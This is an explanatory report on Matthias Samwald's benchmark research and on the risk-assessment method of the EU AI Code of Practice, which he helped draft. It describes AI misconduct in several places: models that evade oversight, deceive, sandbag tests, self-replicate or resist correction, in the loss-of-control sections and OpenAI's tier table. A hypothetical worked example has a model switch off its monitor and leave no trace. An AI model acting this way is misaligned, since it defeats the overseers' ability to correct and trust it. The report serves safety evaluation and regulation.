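# Matthias Samwald's public views on frontier AI risk and how to govern it

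## Who is Matthias Samwald, and how did he come to work on AI risk?

Matthias Samwald is an associate professor at the Institute of Artificial Intelligence of the Medical University of Vienna (MedUni Vienna), where he leads a small research group on AI in biomedicine. Outside medicine, he is best known for helping to write the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), a voluntary document published in July 2025 that companies can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. He chaired the working group on how developers should identify and assess the most serious risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In 2026 he joined the Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who advise on enforcing the Act. Before taking on these roles, he worked in medical informatics and then spent several years researching how scientists measure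 AI.

### From personalised medicine to AI benchmarks

The largest medical project in his career is Ubiquitous Pharmacogenomics (U-PGx). Pharmacogenomics is the study of how a person's genes change the effect of a drug, which doctors can use to adjust prescriptions. According to MedUni Vienna's *U-PGx*, the EU gave the consortium €15 million to bring genetic testing and computer-based decision support to 8,000 patients in seven countries, and to find out whether this was cost-effective and improved their health. Leiden University Medical Center led the consortium, and Samwald led the Viennese part. MedUni Vienna later reported 30 percent fewer side effects when doctors matched drugs to patients' DNA. Samwald also co-wrote *Pharmacogenomics decision support in the U-PGx project* (Blagec, Swen and colleagues, 2022), which covers the software. On his group's website, he calls himself a co-initiator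 of the project and stresses that it had to work in very different hospitals and under different national rules.

The same EU grant helped to pay for two studies of AI benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed test, usually a set of data with a scoring rule, on which researchers compare models. Samwald's group began with the scoring rules. *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues, 2020) examined metrics, the formulas that turn a model's answers into a score, using 32,209 results on 2,298 benchmark datasets from Papers With Code, an open online repository. The repository held 812 names for metrics, including 63 for the F1 score alone, and manual sorting reduced the list to 187. The repository recorded a single metric for 77.2% of the datasets. Accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, was the most common metric,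 used for 38% of the datasets.

Accuracy is misleading when one answer is far more common than the others. If 95% of the cases in a test belong to class A, a program that answers "A" every time scores 95% without distinguishing between classes. One alternative the paper discusses is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which takes account of right and wrong predictions for both classes. It ranges from −1 when every prediction is wrong to +1 when every prediction is right, with 0 for guesswork. The coefficient is undefined for the program that always answers "A", but researchers can set it to zero, the same score as guesswork. None of the 2,298 datasets used this coefficient. Blagec and colleagues acknowledge that the 77.2% may be too high, because the people who enter results in the repository sometimes pick one metric from a paper that reports several.

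Even a well-chosen metric stops being informative once models have reached the top of the test. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) followed 3,765 benchmarks for 947 tasks in computer vision and language processing. Samwald designed and supervised the study, did some of the analysis and wrote major parts of the text, so this paper is better evidence of his own research interests than most. To compare tests with different scales, the team expressed each new record as a share of all the progress so far on that benchmark:

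r_i = (R_i − R_{i−1}) / (M − A)

R_i is the new record, R_{i−1} is the record before it, A is the first result and M is the best result to date. If the first result was 50 and the best is 90, a rise in the record from 60 to 80 counts as 0.5.

Only about half of the benchmarks had results from three or more points in time. The team took 654 benchmarks with a longer history and sorted their 1,079 curves of record scores by shape. Of these curves, 460 rose fairly steadily, 378 came near their ceiling early and then hardly moved, and 241 stayed flat before jumping suddenly. Ott and colleagues concluded that progress on a given task is hard to predict. They recommended benchmarks that cover several kinds of task, report several measures instead of one total, and resemble real use.

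A flat curve, though, may mean that models have solved the test, methods have stalled, or researchers have lost interest. The formula cannot separate these cases because M is the best score reported, not the best score possible. The data were also incomplete. From a sample of 365 papers, the team estimated that the repository held about a third of all record results. The team describes the paper's subject as the practice of benchmarking more than the growth of AI capability, and it would be wrong to cite the paper as a forecast.

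*Benchmark datasets driving artificial intelligence development fail to capture the needs of medical professionals* (Blagec, Kraiger and colleagues, 2022) examined whether benchmarks resemble the work that doctors want help with. The team catalogued 450 datasets for clinical and biomedical language processing, of which 205 met their definition of a benchmark. Two physicians on the team then judged clinical relevance. They found 117 benchmarks that tested narrow technical skills of some use to medicine, and only 18 that tested a task from clinical practice. The team compared these with an earlier survey of the activities that healthcare practitioners would most like to automate. Of the top 15 activities within reach of language processing, 11 had no directly relevant benchmark, including entering patient data, scheduling appointments and developing treatment plans. Processing medical images,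 which ranked last of the 15, had nine directly relevant benchmarks.

Some of the existing tests were also poor. One question about a medical image was "What is not pictured in this image?" The count leaves out private hospital data because it includes only datasets open to other researchers. Privacy rules keep much clinical data closed, so some of the gap may be due to hospitals not sharing data.

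All of these figures describe AI research before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and are now of historical interest. In these papers, Samwald and his co-authors repeatedly ask whether a score means what its readers take it to mean. That question also matters when judging whether a model is dangerous, but the papers apply it to scientific practice and to useful work in hospitals. Jan Brauner, who co-wrote the saturation study, had a post at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a centre known for research on existential risk. His listed contribution was feedback on the analyses and the manuscript, so his involvement is weak evidence that Samwald already had his later worries in 2022.

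### Language models and a system to check them

In 2023 the group turned to large language models in its papers. *ThoughtSource*, by Ott, Hebenstreit and colleagues (2023), is a software library and collection of "chains of thought", the reasoning steps that a model writes out before answering. It brought together 15 question-answering datasets, seven of them scientific or medical, so that researchers could study the reasoning, test it and train models on it.

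Later that year, Hebenstreit, Praas and Samwald (2023) published *A collection of principles for guiding and evaluating large language models*, which bears directly on AI safety. They drew 220 principles from 30 documents, on subjects from human critical thinking to AI regulation, and condensed them to 37. Most concern the ordinary quality of answers, such as whether they are relevant, logically sound and suitably confident. Others are meant to prevent deception, manipulation and harm. The researchers asked 66 experts to rate the list, but only seven replied, sometimes with opposite verdicts on the same item, so the survey validates very little. In the discussion, they write that it is very uncertain whether advanced models will follow the principles developers give them, and they call their approach only one part of a strategy for alignment, that is, for making models act as people intend.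 They also expected to add new concerns as AI systems came to act more autonomously.

MedUni Vienna's *Safeguards for biomedical language models*, a proposal from the same period, describes a practical remedy for medicine called "AI safeguarding AI". It is an undated call for student theses, with Samwald as the contact. A doctor puts a question to a primary system such as GPT-4, which is instructed to give a structured answer with supporting evidence. A separate "safeguard AI" checks the answer against a set of rules, summarises its shortcomings and gives it an overall trust score. The primary system can then use this criticism, along with further questions from the doctor, to revise its answer for another check. The doctor makes the final decision.

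The extra system is needed because many clinics don't have time to check every statement by hand, and the strongest models are closed products whose internals a hospital cannot inspect. But the checker may be a language model too, and may miss the same errors or raise false alarms. The suggested student projects include automatic fact-checking against specialist books and test cases built from patient examples, which could help with both problems. The call reports no results, so it shows only what the group wanted to try and is not evidence that the method works.

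By the middle of the decade, the group described its purpose as developing policies for the use of general-purpose AI in research and medicine, with the aim of keeping its benefits and limiting "associated systemic risks" (MedUni Vienna's *Samwald Group*). Samwald writes that his mission is to explore how such systems can speed up science and improve health, and he presents the search for large-scale risks as the other half of the group's work. He does not say when or why the group added that half. He comes closest to giving a reason in a statement on his appointment, in MedUni Vienna's *Matthias Samwald helps shape the world's first practice guidelines for artificial intelligence* (2024), which mentions both the promise of these models for medicine and the need to take systemic risks seriously. The statement does not suggest a break with his earlier work.

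### The AI Act and the writing of the Code

"Systemic risk" is a legal term in the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. The Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which companies can build into many products. A model's provider is the company or body that develops it and places it on the EU market. A systemic risk is a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced of these models, with large effects on the EU market or society. A biased hiring tool may do harm without meeting this definition.

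The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. This threshold uses training compute as a stand-in for capability, which is harder to measure. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, listed GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models above the threshold. Article 55 of the Act requires their providers to test the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack.

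These binding duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Act gives little detail on how to fulfil them. The Code provides that detail, and signing it is voluntary. A provider that signs and follows the Code has a recognised way to demonstrate compliance. CSET calls this a "presumption of conformity", which is a little too strong, since the Act reserves that phrase for official technical standards. A provider that does not sign has to convince the regulator by other means. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, but the duties still apply to it.

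The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, organised the drafting of the Code and appointed independent experts to lead it. About 1,000 participants from business, science and civil society took part in four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three covered how to identify and assess systemic risks, technical measures against them, and governance inside the companies. Those three groups' work became the Safety and Security Chapter, the part of the Code for models with systemic risk.

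Samwald chaired Working Group 2, on risk identification and assessment. Both he and his university call him a "co-chair", but the group's other two leaders were vice-chairs: Marta Ziosi, of the AI Governance Initiative in Oxford, and Alexander Zacherl, an early member of the UK's AI Safety Institute. Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, introduced the chapter's drafters to an audience of AI safety researchers and described Samwald as a professor "who's been doing good work on evals" (model evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do). Siméon Campos runs SaferAI, an organisation that advises on AI risk management, and he considers the Code a major success, so he is inclined to speak well of its drafters. Still, his remark suggests that people in the field connected Samwald with measurement more than with any particular theory of catastrophe.

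The chairs published a first draft on 14 November 2024. MedUni Vienna expected the final version by May 2025, but it appeared on 10 July, as the last of four drafts. By Campos's count, the drafting included more than ten workshops with the companies whose models the Code would cover. Three chairs and six vice-chairs drafted the Safety and Security Chapter under pressure from all these sides, and no passage in it is credited to an individual.

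### What counts as evidence of his views

The best evidence of Samwald's views is what he has said or written in his own name, but this amounts to a few sentences in the university's November 2024 announcement and the mission statement on his website. Remarks in an employer's press release tend to be short and agreeable, and these show which subjects he chose to raise, but not how likely he thinks a disaster is or which danger he would put first. News searches in English and German found no long interview with him.

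His research papers are more detailed, and he shares responsibility for their conclusions with his co-authors. They are strong evidence of how he thinks about tests and scores, but weak evidence of his views on subjects they do not cover. The pages of the research group he leads are a fair guide to the group's priorities, but they are not statements of his personal views.

The Code and the other documents he issued with fellow chairs need more careful interpretation, because they show what he was prepared to put forward jointly after months of negotiation. He may have wanted some rules to be stricter and others looser, and readers could not tell from the published text. When he signed a public appeal, he chose freely to add his name, but signatories usually have no hand in the wording. His signature is therefore good evidence that he supports the appeal's main demand, but much weaker evidence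 that he agrees with all its arguments.

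## Which dangers does he see in advanced AI?

Samwald has named four dangers in his own words: large-scale disinformation, loss of control over autonomous AI, powerful tools in the hands of malevolent people, and a breakdown in the way science checks itself. The first two come from a statement that MedUni Vienna published in November 2024, and the other two from his research group's website. He spends about a sentence on the subject in each source and doesn't explain how the harm would come about. The Safety and Security Chapter of the Code is much more detailed, but nine people wrote it together.

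### Four dangers in his own words

In the 2024 statement, he said systemic risks ranged from disinformation to "fundamental challenges in the control of autonomous AI systems". Both examples were on a first list of systemic risks that he and the twelve other chairs and vice-chairs had published four days earlier, in Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues' *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). The statement therefore shows that he stood behind the list, but not that he would have chosen these examples without it.

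Disinformation predates language models, which mainly reduce the work it takes. One operator can use them to produce thousands of messages in many languages, tailor each to its reader and answer replies. The first draft's examples of the damage include election interference and loss of trust in the media. People who can no longer tell real reports from invented ones may stop believing either, so a campaign can do harm even if few people accept its claims.

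Samwald worries about losing control of systems that carry out long tasks without a person approving each step. If such a system pursues a goal its operators did not intend, and can hide this or resist correction, they may notice too late. Companies also run many copies of the same model, so a single fault can appear in thousands of places at once.

On his group's website, Samwald also lists "the empowerment of malevolent actors" as a danger. Serious attacks usually require rare expertise, and a model that supplies it could let a small group do what once took a large organisation. He does not say which actors or weapons he has in mind, though biological misuse is a natural guess because his group works in biomedicine.

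The other danger on the website is "the breakdown of established processes of scientific evaluation and oversight". Peer review, ethics committees and drug approval all depend on experts having time to examine new work. If AI produces results faster than people can check them, institutions must either delay the results or leave more of the checking to machines. Errors could then pass into medical guidelines and reach many patients. This is the most distinctive of his four concerns, as no draft of the Code lists it as a systemic risk. The nearest phrase, in the first draft, is "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge". It is also the concern closest to his earlier research on misleading test scores.

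### Benefits from the same capabilities

Samwald usually mentions AI's potential benefits for medicine alongside these dangers. The 2024 statement lists faster research and better diagnosis before the risks. On the website, his group's aims include removing barriers to "new, life-saving therapies", which implies that too much caution also does harm. MedUni Vienna's page on the group describes the coming advances as fast and possibly disruptive, and therefore calls for policy to adapt quickly. The faster research he hopes for could also overwhelm scientific review.

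Beneficial and harmful uses of knowledge are hard to separate in biology. Knowing how a virus enters human cells helps researchers design vaccines, but it could also help someone make the virus more dangerous. Training a model to refuse all questions about virology would obstruct far more scientists than attackers.

The final text of the Code, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, addresses this problem in its sixth recital, one of the opening statements that guide how to read the rules. In it, providers that have signed the Code recognise the value of "mitigating biosecurity risks without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", and accept that such precision takes more technical effort than blunter methods. The recital fits Samwald's own statements well, and he was the only one of the chapter's three chairs who worked at a medical university, but it is a joint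 text. A recital creates no separate duty, so a provider that blocks too much biology does not break a specific rule.

In all the drafts, the chairs made a broader version of the same point, noting that many dangerous capabilities are also important for beneficial uses. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also had a note protecting legitimate research in fields related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Neither note appears in the recitals of the final text.

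### The four risks that every signatory must assess

Under the final text, every signatory has to assess four "specified systemic risks", whatever other risks it finds. One is that a model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, for instance by making it much easier for an attacker to obtain a weapon. Another is cyber offence, where a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical infrastructure. A third is harmful manipulation, where a model enables the strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do.

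The remaining risk, loss of control, is the only one that does not require an ill-intentioned user. The chapter defines it as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Because of the word "reliably", a model that obeys most of the time could still meet the definition. The definition does not require the model to be conscious or hostile, or the result to be a catastrophe. Possible causes include misalignment with human intent or values, deception, self-replication, resistance to goal changes, and autonomous work on improving AI.

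An appendix separates a model's capabilities, the things it can do, from its propensities, the things it tends to do. It lists fourteen capabilities and ten propensities as possible sources of systemic risk. The capabilities most relevant to control include:

- operating autonomously and planning over long periods;
- recognising when an evaluation is under way;
- evading human oversight;
- replicating or improving itself, and automating AI research.

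The propensities include misalignment, a tendency to deceive, "power-seeking", collusion with other AI systems, and "lawlessness" (acting without reasonable regard for legal duties). A model that could copy itself to another server but never tries is less dangerous than one that does try, so an assessor needs to know about both capabilities and propensities. The circumstances of use also matter, such as the model's access to tools, the level of human oversight and how easily someone can remove the safeguards.

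The chapter defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, so assessors can apply the definition without settling whether a model has intentions. One example is a model that detects a test and deliberately does badly. The lists of dangerous capabilities and propensities are unusually specific for a regulatory text, and Campos told his audience that he had never seen such good taxonomies of them.

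### From six risks to four

The list changed considerably over eight months. The table shows which risks each version required signatories to treat as systemic.

| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyber offence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
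| Manipulation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes, as "loss of human oversight" | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Within loss of human oversight | Within loss of control | Within loss of control |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Yes | Yes | No, for potential consideration | No, an example to consider |

The chairs presented the first list as provisional and asked readers what should make a risk systemic, which risks to add, and how to treat AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. In the second draft, they published the criteria behind their choices. Some concerned the harm itself: whether it could spread quickly, trigger further harms, be irreversible, or be caused by a few people. Others were practical, such as whether major international reports recognised the risk and whether a provider could assess it.

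The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) returned to the name "loss of control" because stakeholders had found it clearer than "loss of human oversight". From the second draft onwards, the chairs no longer gave automated AI research its own entry and treated it as one route to losing control. They were concerned that AI could speed up AI development and lead to unpredictable new models.

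The final text covers disinformation, the first danger listed in Samwald's 2024 statement, more narrowly than the first draft, which named it under manipulation. In the final text, a disinformation campaign counts as harmful manipulation only if the model enables strategic distortion through persuasion, deception or personal targeting. Any other flood of false content is only an example for signatories to consider. Samwald's statement has no such limit, but it is too short to show whether he disagreed with the narrower rule.

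### Speculative dangers and present harms

Critics objected from the start that the list favoured remote dangers over harms that people already suffer. Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, made this case in detail in its *EU AI Act* (2024). Its researchers considered AI-assisted weapons a remote concern and called loss of control "a speculative notion without a clear definition or threat model". They argued that manipulation depends too much on context to measure in the model alone. They expected more harm from careless commercial use on a huge scale, such as faulty AI-written code that causes a global computer outage, or poor AI summaries of people's lives that officials use to decide on unemployment benefits.

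They also suspected that the list followed the priorities of the largest developers, whose own safety policies covered the same subjects. Smaller developers would then have to spend money on dangers on which little shared research existed. Hugging Face has an interest in this argument because many small and open developers use its platform, but the second draft gives it some support. One of the chairs' criteria was that existing work, including work by providers, had shown how to assess the risk, which favours dangers that large companies already study.

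The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital rights organisation, similarly complained that the draft neglected proven risks to fundamental rights in favour of "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood".

The chairs' reply, which is spread across the drafts, rests partly on precaution. In the first draft, they wanted stricter measures for "uncertain risks of severe harm", and in the second they invoked the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess. If a harm would be fast and irreversible, waiting for proof may mean waiting until it has happened. That is a good reason to examine loss of control, but it does not determine how much effort to divert from harms with better evidence.

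Their other reason was the Act's legal definition of systemic risk, which requires the risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) prints this definition beside the final list. Discrimination fits it poorly, since much weaker models can also produce biased results. In the third draft, the chairs said the risks they had left out were serious but better handled by other laws, including the Act's rules for AI systems and the EU's laws on data protection and online platforms.

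Removing discrimination from the required list drew the sharpest protests. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) noted that the AI Act's definition of systemic risk explicitly mentions fundamental rights, and that one of the Act's recitals gives harmful bias and discrimination as an example. In the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), politicians who had negotiated the Act told the European Commission that they had never meant assessing such risks to be voluntary. They called the change "dangerous, undemocratic" and a source of legal uncertainty.

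Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* (2025) also pointed to the chairs' note that systemic risk tiers, the predefined levels of risk that determine safeguards, would be compulsory only for the selected risks. In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil society groups warned that outside assessors would be limited to the risks a provider had chosen to identify. This practical objection is stronger than the complaint about speculation, because it holds no matter how likely loss of control is.

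The final text partly addresses the critics' concerns. When signatories search for further systemic risks, they must draw on a list of examples that includes discrimination, privacy, democratic processes and the concentration of power. For each systemic risk they identify, they must set tiers or, where tiers are unsuitable, other criteria. The appendix now includes capabilities that could cause persistent and serious infringements of fundamental rights. But a provider may still conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model, which it cannot do for the four specified risks.

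Hugging Face's researchers were not satisfied with the third draft either, and their *EU AI Act* (2025) called the selected risks a "fundamental issue". Their description of loss of control as speculative is now out of date, because they were judging the models of 2024, which were far less capable than today's. The final text also includes the definition they found missing. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, note that Californian law also addresses the risk. According to The Irish Times (2026), the Commission has hired outside specialists, including the testing organisation METR, to help its regulators spot signs of models escaping human oversight. Official attention does not show how likely the danger is, and the concept is still under discussion. *Reframing AI loss of control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives a fresh account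 of what the term means.

### What he has not said

Searches in English and German found no public statement in which Samwald gives a probability of catastrophe or a date for human-level AI. He writes on his website that general-purpose systems perform a growing number of tasks "at near-human levels", but this describes current systems. He has not ranked his four dangers or said whether he thinks any of them could threaten humanity's survival. But he signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a joint appeal with a warning about human control of AI.

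Companies must say more on this point under the Code than he has said in public. Signatories must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have already reached, though they may give a range or a probability distribution. The chairs published no such estimate of their own. In the third draft, they cited a "time of high uncertainty" as a reason not to settle on too small a set of risks.

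## How should developers find and assess these risks?

Samwald's working group handled risk assessment, and the Safety and Security Chapter is the most detailed method he has put his name to. Like the rest of the Code, it is a joint text. The nine chairs and vice-chairs called it "the best framework of its kind in the world" in a joint statement on the day of publication, while acknowledging difficult trade-offs.

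Under the European Commission's final text, a signatory identifies a model's systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again from identification. It may not go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model until the risks are acceptable, and it may have to restrict or recall a model that is already on the market.

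A provider must complete a full assessment before putting a model on the EU market, and another whenever it has reason to think its earlier justification no longer holds, for instance after a serious incident or a large gain in capability. If the provider is changing the model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. It must also send the AI Office an updated report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed.

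Between full assessments, providers run lighter tests, often automated, at trigger points they have chosen in advance, such as a set amount of training compute or a wider release. A worrying result should lead to a deeper assessment.

### Finding the risks

Every signatory's list starts with the four specified risks. To find others, the signatory considers possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It draws on incident reports, what it knows about similar models, and warnings from the AI Office or the Scientific Panel. It then examines where each candidate risk comes from and how it would spread, and keeps those that meet the Act's definition of systemic risk.

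The provider writes scenarios for each risk on the list. "Loss of control" is too broad to test, but a scenario that specifies the model, its access and what it does suggests what to measure. Campos considers this one of the chapter's biggest changes. He argued that companies had rarely described the events they were trying to prevent, so outsiders could not tell whether a safety threshold was set at the right level. But the chapter lets each provider decide how many scenarios to write and in what detail, and does not require it to publish them in full.

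Scenarios also cover only the risks somebody has thought of. Campos gives the example of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a new task from its prompt, which appeared without warning and gave attackers more options. The chapter therefore requires some open-ended testing, in which evaluators look for unexpected behaviour instead of working through a list of known risks.

In the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues devote a recital to the precautionary principle, which the second draft had already invoked. They ask signatories to extrapolate from current trends in adoption and research when identifying risks, so a provider should consider what its models are likely to do soon as well as what they do today. This is a fairly mild form of precaution, because the recital does not call for halting development when the evidence is uncertain,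 and in another recital they ask for measures in proportion to the risk.

### Analysing each risk

The provider first gathers information that does not depend on the model, such as scientific literature, past incidents, expert interviews and forecasts of computing power. This helps it design model evaluations, which can include question sets, simulated tasks, attacks by expert testers, and "uplift studies" that compare how well people do a task with and without the model.

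The chapter sets three standards for these evaluations. Internal validity means the result is accurate within the test, which requires large enough samples, repeated runs and a check that the test questions were not in the training data. External validity means the result is a fair guide to behaviour outside the test. Reproducibility means other people can get the same result. These standards are familiar in medicine and close to the concerns of Samwald's earlier work on benchmarks.

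Evaluators must also try hard to bring out what the model can do, which the chapter calls elicitation, because a model may fail a task if it has poor tools or too little computing time. They have to match the effort of a realistic attacker and give the model the kind of tools it will have in ordinary use. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

Risk modelling then traces the steps by which a scenario could lead to harm, and risk estimation attaches a probability and a severity to that harm. Henry Papadatos, who gave feedback on the drafts, welcomed both steps in the AI Frontiers article *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). He wrote that companies had mostly compared test scores with capability thresholds without estimating the risk itself. Campos imagined a company reporting a 1 to 10 percent chance that someone would use its model to kill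 more than a thousand people. He expected companies to keep such figures out of their public summaries, but thought it valuable for governments to have them.

The chapter also accepts estimates without precise probabilities, such as a verbal rating of "moderate" or a grid that combines "unlikely" with "high impact". There is a case for this, because a precise probability for an unprecedented event can hide a lot of guesswork. But an official who reads "moderate" in two companies' reports cannot tell whether the companies mean the same thing by it.

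Analysis continues after release. Providers can collect user feedback, pay people who find faults, watch public forums for signs of misuse, and study usage records in ways that protect privacy. Unless the model is similarly safe or safer, they must give independent researchers free access to it, including a version with the fewest safeguards. Providers may not retaliate against researchers who follow the rules, and can normally delay their publications by no more than 30 business days.

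### Tiers and forecasts

A provider decides whether a risk is acceptable by comparing its findings with systemic risk tiers. It must define the tiers by what a model can do, but it may add other measures, such as the model's propensities or a risk estimate. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level. The provider also states in advance which safeguards each tier requires, and leaves a safety margin in case tests are weak, capabilities later improve or safeguards fail.

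OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices fit the Code and Californian law. The framework has three tiers for loss of control, which combine a model's ability to work alone with its ability to avoid detection.

| Tier | Working alone | Escaping oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completes complex tasks with several steps, below expert level | Deceives in narrow tests that strongly prompt it to |
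| 2 | Roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks | Reliably evades many kinds of test, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
| 3 | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, for long periods | Monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out evasion |

OpenAI calls most of this scheme exploratory. It says it decides in advance which test results would suggest that a model has reached a new tier, but its public document gives no scores, so outsiders cannot check whether the tiers are measurable. The top tier is also hard to detect, because a model reaches it partly by defeating the methods that would reveal it. OpenAI responds by treating a model as having crossed a threshold when the company cannot rule this out, and it has already done so with some models.

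Providers must forecast when they will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. These forecasts help them build safeguards in time, since a company that expects to reach the next tier in a year needs to start now. METR (2025) included a section for the forecasts in a template that companies can adapt. OpenAI's public framework contains no such forecasts, though the version a provider gives the AI Office must include them.

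Forecasting was a main subject at the third meeting of the Signatory Taskforce, where signatories and the AI Office discuss how to apply the Code. CADE, a digital policy project, reports in *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* that participants considered combining the companies' estimates into a regularly updated view of the whole industry. This would reduce the effect of any one firm's optimism. But each company defines its own tiers, so two forecasts for "tier 3" may be about quite different models. The group would need some common definitions for an average to be meaningful.

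Participants at the same meeting discussed realistic scenarios for harmful manipulation, for example through chatbots, other applications or the mass distribution of AI-generated content. Providers need help with this. OpenAI says its approach to manipulation is at an early stage, has published no tiers for it, and argues that monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand. That may well be right about influence campaigns, which depend on who spreads a message and how. But the chapter requires tiers for all four specified risks, including manipulation, and allows other criteria only for the rest, so on the public evidence OpenAI does not yet meet the requirement.

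### Independent evaluators

Outside experts, as well as the provider's own staff, must test the model. The outside experts must have expertise in the risk concerned, have good information security and be independent of the provider, including financially. The provider must give them enough time, computing power and access to the model. Papadatos saw outside testing as an answer to the old complaint that AI companies assess their own models.

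A provider need not appoint outside evaluators for a model that is about as safe as, or safer than, one already assessed. It is also excused if it searches early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and still finds nobody qualified. It must then treat the missing evaluation as additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but companies could end up using it routinely if they set terms that few evaluators can accept.

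Anthropic, which also signed the Code, lists METR and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes among the bodies that have evaluated its models. It publishes risk reports on its systems every three to six months, and these are open to outside review.

### A worked example: a model that can work alone

Suppose a provider is about to release a model that writes software with little supervision. The provider, its tiers and all the figures here are invented.

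**Identification.** The provider must assess loss of control because it is a specified risk. The provider notes that its model plans well over long periods and that some customers will let the model change their computer systems. In one scenario, a monitoring program gets in the way of the model's task, and the model switches it off and leaves no trace in the records, so nobody can see what the model does next.

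**Analysis.** A model reaches the provider's second tier when it completes half of a set of software tasks that take an expert a day. In a standard test the model completes 44%, which would leave it in the first tier. With better tools and more computing time it completes 61%, so it belongs in the second. Evaluators then give it 200 tasks in which it could disable a monitor, and it does so in six, or 3%. With so few cases, the true rate in such tests could plausibly be from about 1% to 6%.

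The risk model multiplies four numbers: how often the AI model will work with access to a monitor, how often it will tamper with the monitor, how often the provider will miss the tampering, and how often missed tampering will cause serious harm.

| Illustrative estimate | First assessment | With new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks a year with access to a monitor | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Share in which the model tampers | 3% | 3% |
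| Share of tampering that goes unnoticed | 2% | 0.5% |
| Share of unnoticed cases that cause serious harm | 1% | 1% |
| Expected serious events a year | 0.06 | 0.0015 |

An average of 0.06 events a year means roughly a 6% chance of at least one event in a year. That exceeds the provider's 1% limit for the second tier, so the provider cannot release the model.

The provider removes the model's access to the monitor in nine out of ten tasks and adds a second monitor that the model cannot reach. It repeats the assessment, and outside evaluators try to defeat the new safeguards. The estimate falls to 0.15%. It would be 0.3% even if the tampering rate were 6%, so the provider accepts the risk and explains its reasons to the AI Office. It also forecasts a 25% chance of reaching the third tier within a year.

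**Monitoring.** Three months after release, usage records show that customers are leaving the model running for weeks at a time. The scenarios were based on one-day runs, so the provider has to assess the risk again.

The tampering rate is the least reliable number in the table because it comes from tests. If the model tampers ten times as often in real use, the final estimate rises to 1.5%, which means the provider has released a model that exceeds the provider's own limit.

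### Limits that providers set for themselves

The provider in the example chose the 1% limit itself, as providers do under the Code. A company more willing to take risks could have chosen 10%. Papadatos contrasts this with aviation, where the American regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flight. He wants regulators to set limits for AI too, but concedes that this is hard to do for every risk while the methods are so new. Aviation rules are based on long experience of flights and accidents, and nobody has comparable data on loss of control over AI.

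Defenders of the chapter reply that fixing criteria in advance does constrain companies. CSET argues that it prevents a company from quietly raising its risk tolerance when a launch is near. The provider must also justify its criteria to the AI Office, and Campos adds that every detailed rule serves a general duty to keep risks acceptable, which makes it harder to follow a rule's wording while defeating its purpose. These are fair points, but the safeguards depend on somebody checking that providers follow them. Providers need to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and CSET thinks the public will see too little.

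IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the technology trade group CCIA made the opposite complaint, that the final Code was too prescriptive. Anthropic supported the Code and argued that good policies must be flexible because the technology changes quickly.

Competition puts more pressure on the limits companies set for themselves. Some company frameworks have "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a provider exceed its own limits if a rival has already released something unsafe. Used without restriction, these clauses could let the least careful company set the limit for everyone. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), the AI Office told signatories in July that such clauses are only for exceptional circumstances and need appropriate safeguards.

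Papadatos points out that the Code also doesn't cover a model used only inside a company, for example to speed up AI research, because it never reaches the market. This is a serious omission for loss of control, since such a model may have access to the systems that train and monitor its successors. OpenAI says it applies its process to internal use "in some cases", where a model might get around oversight.

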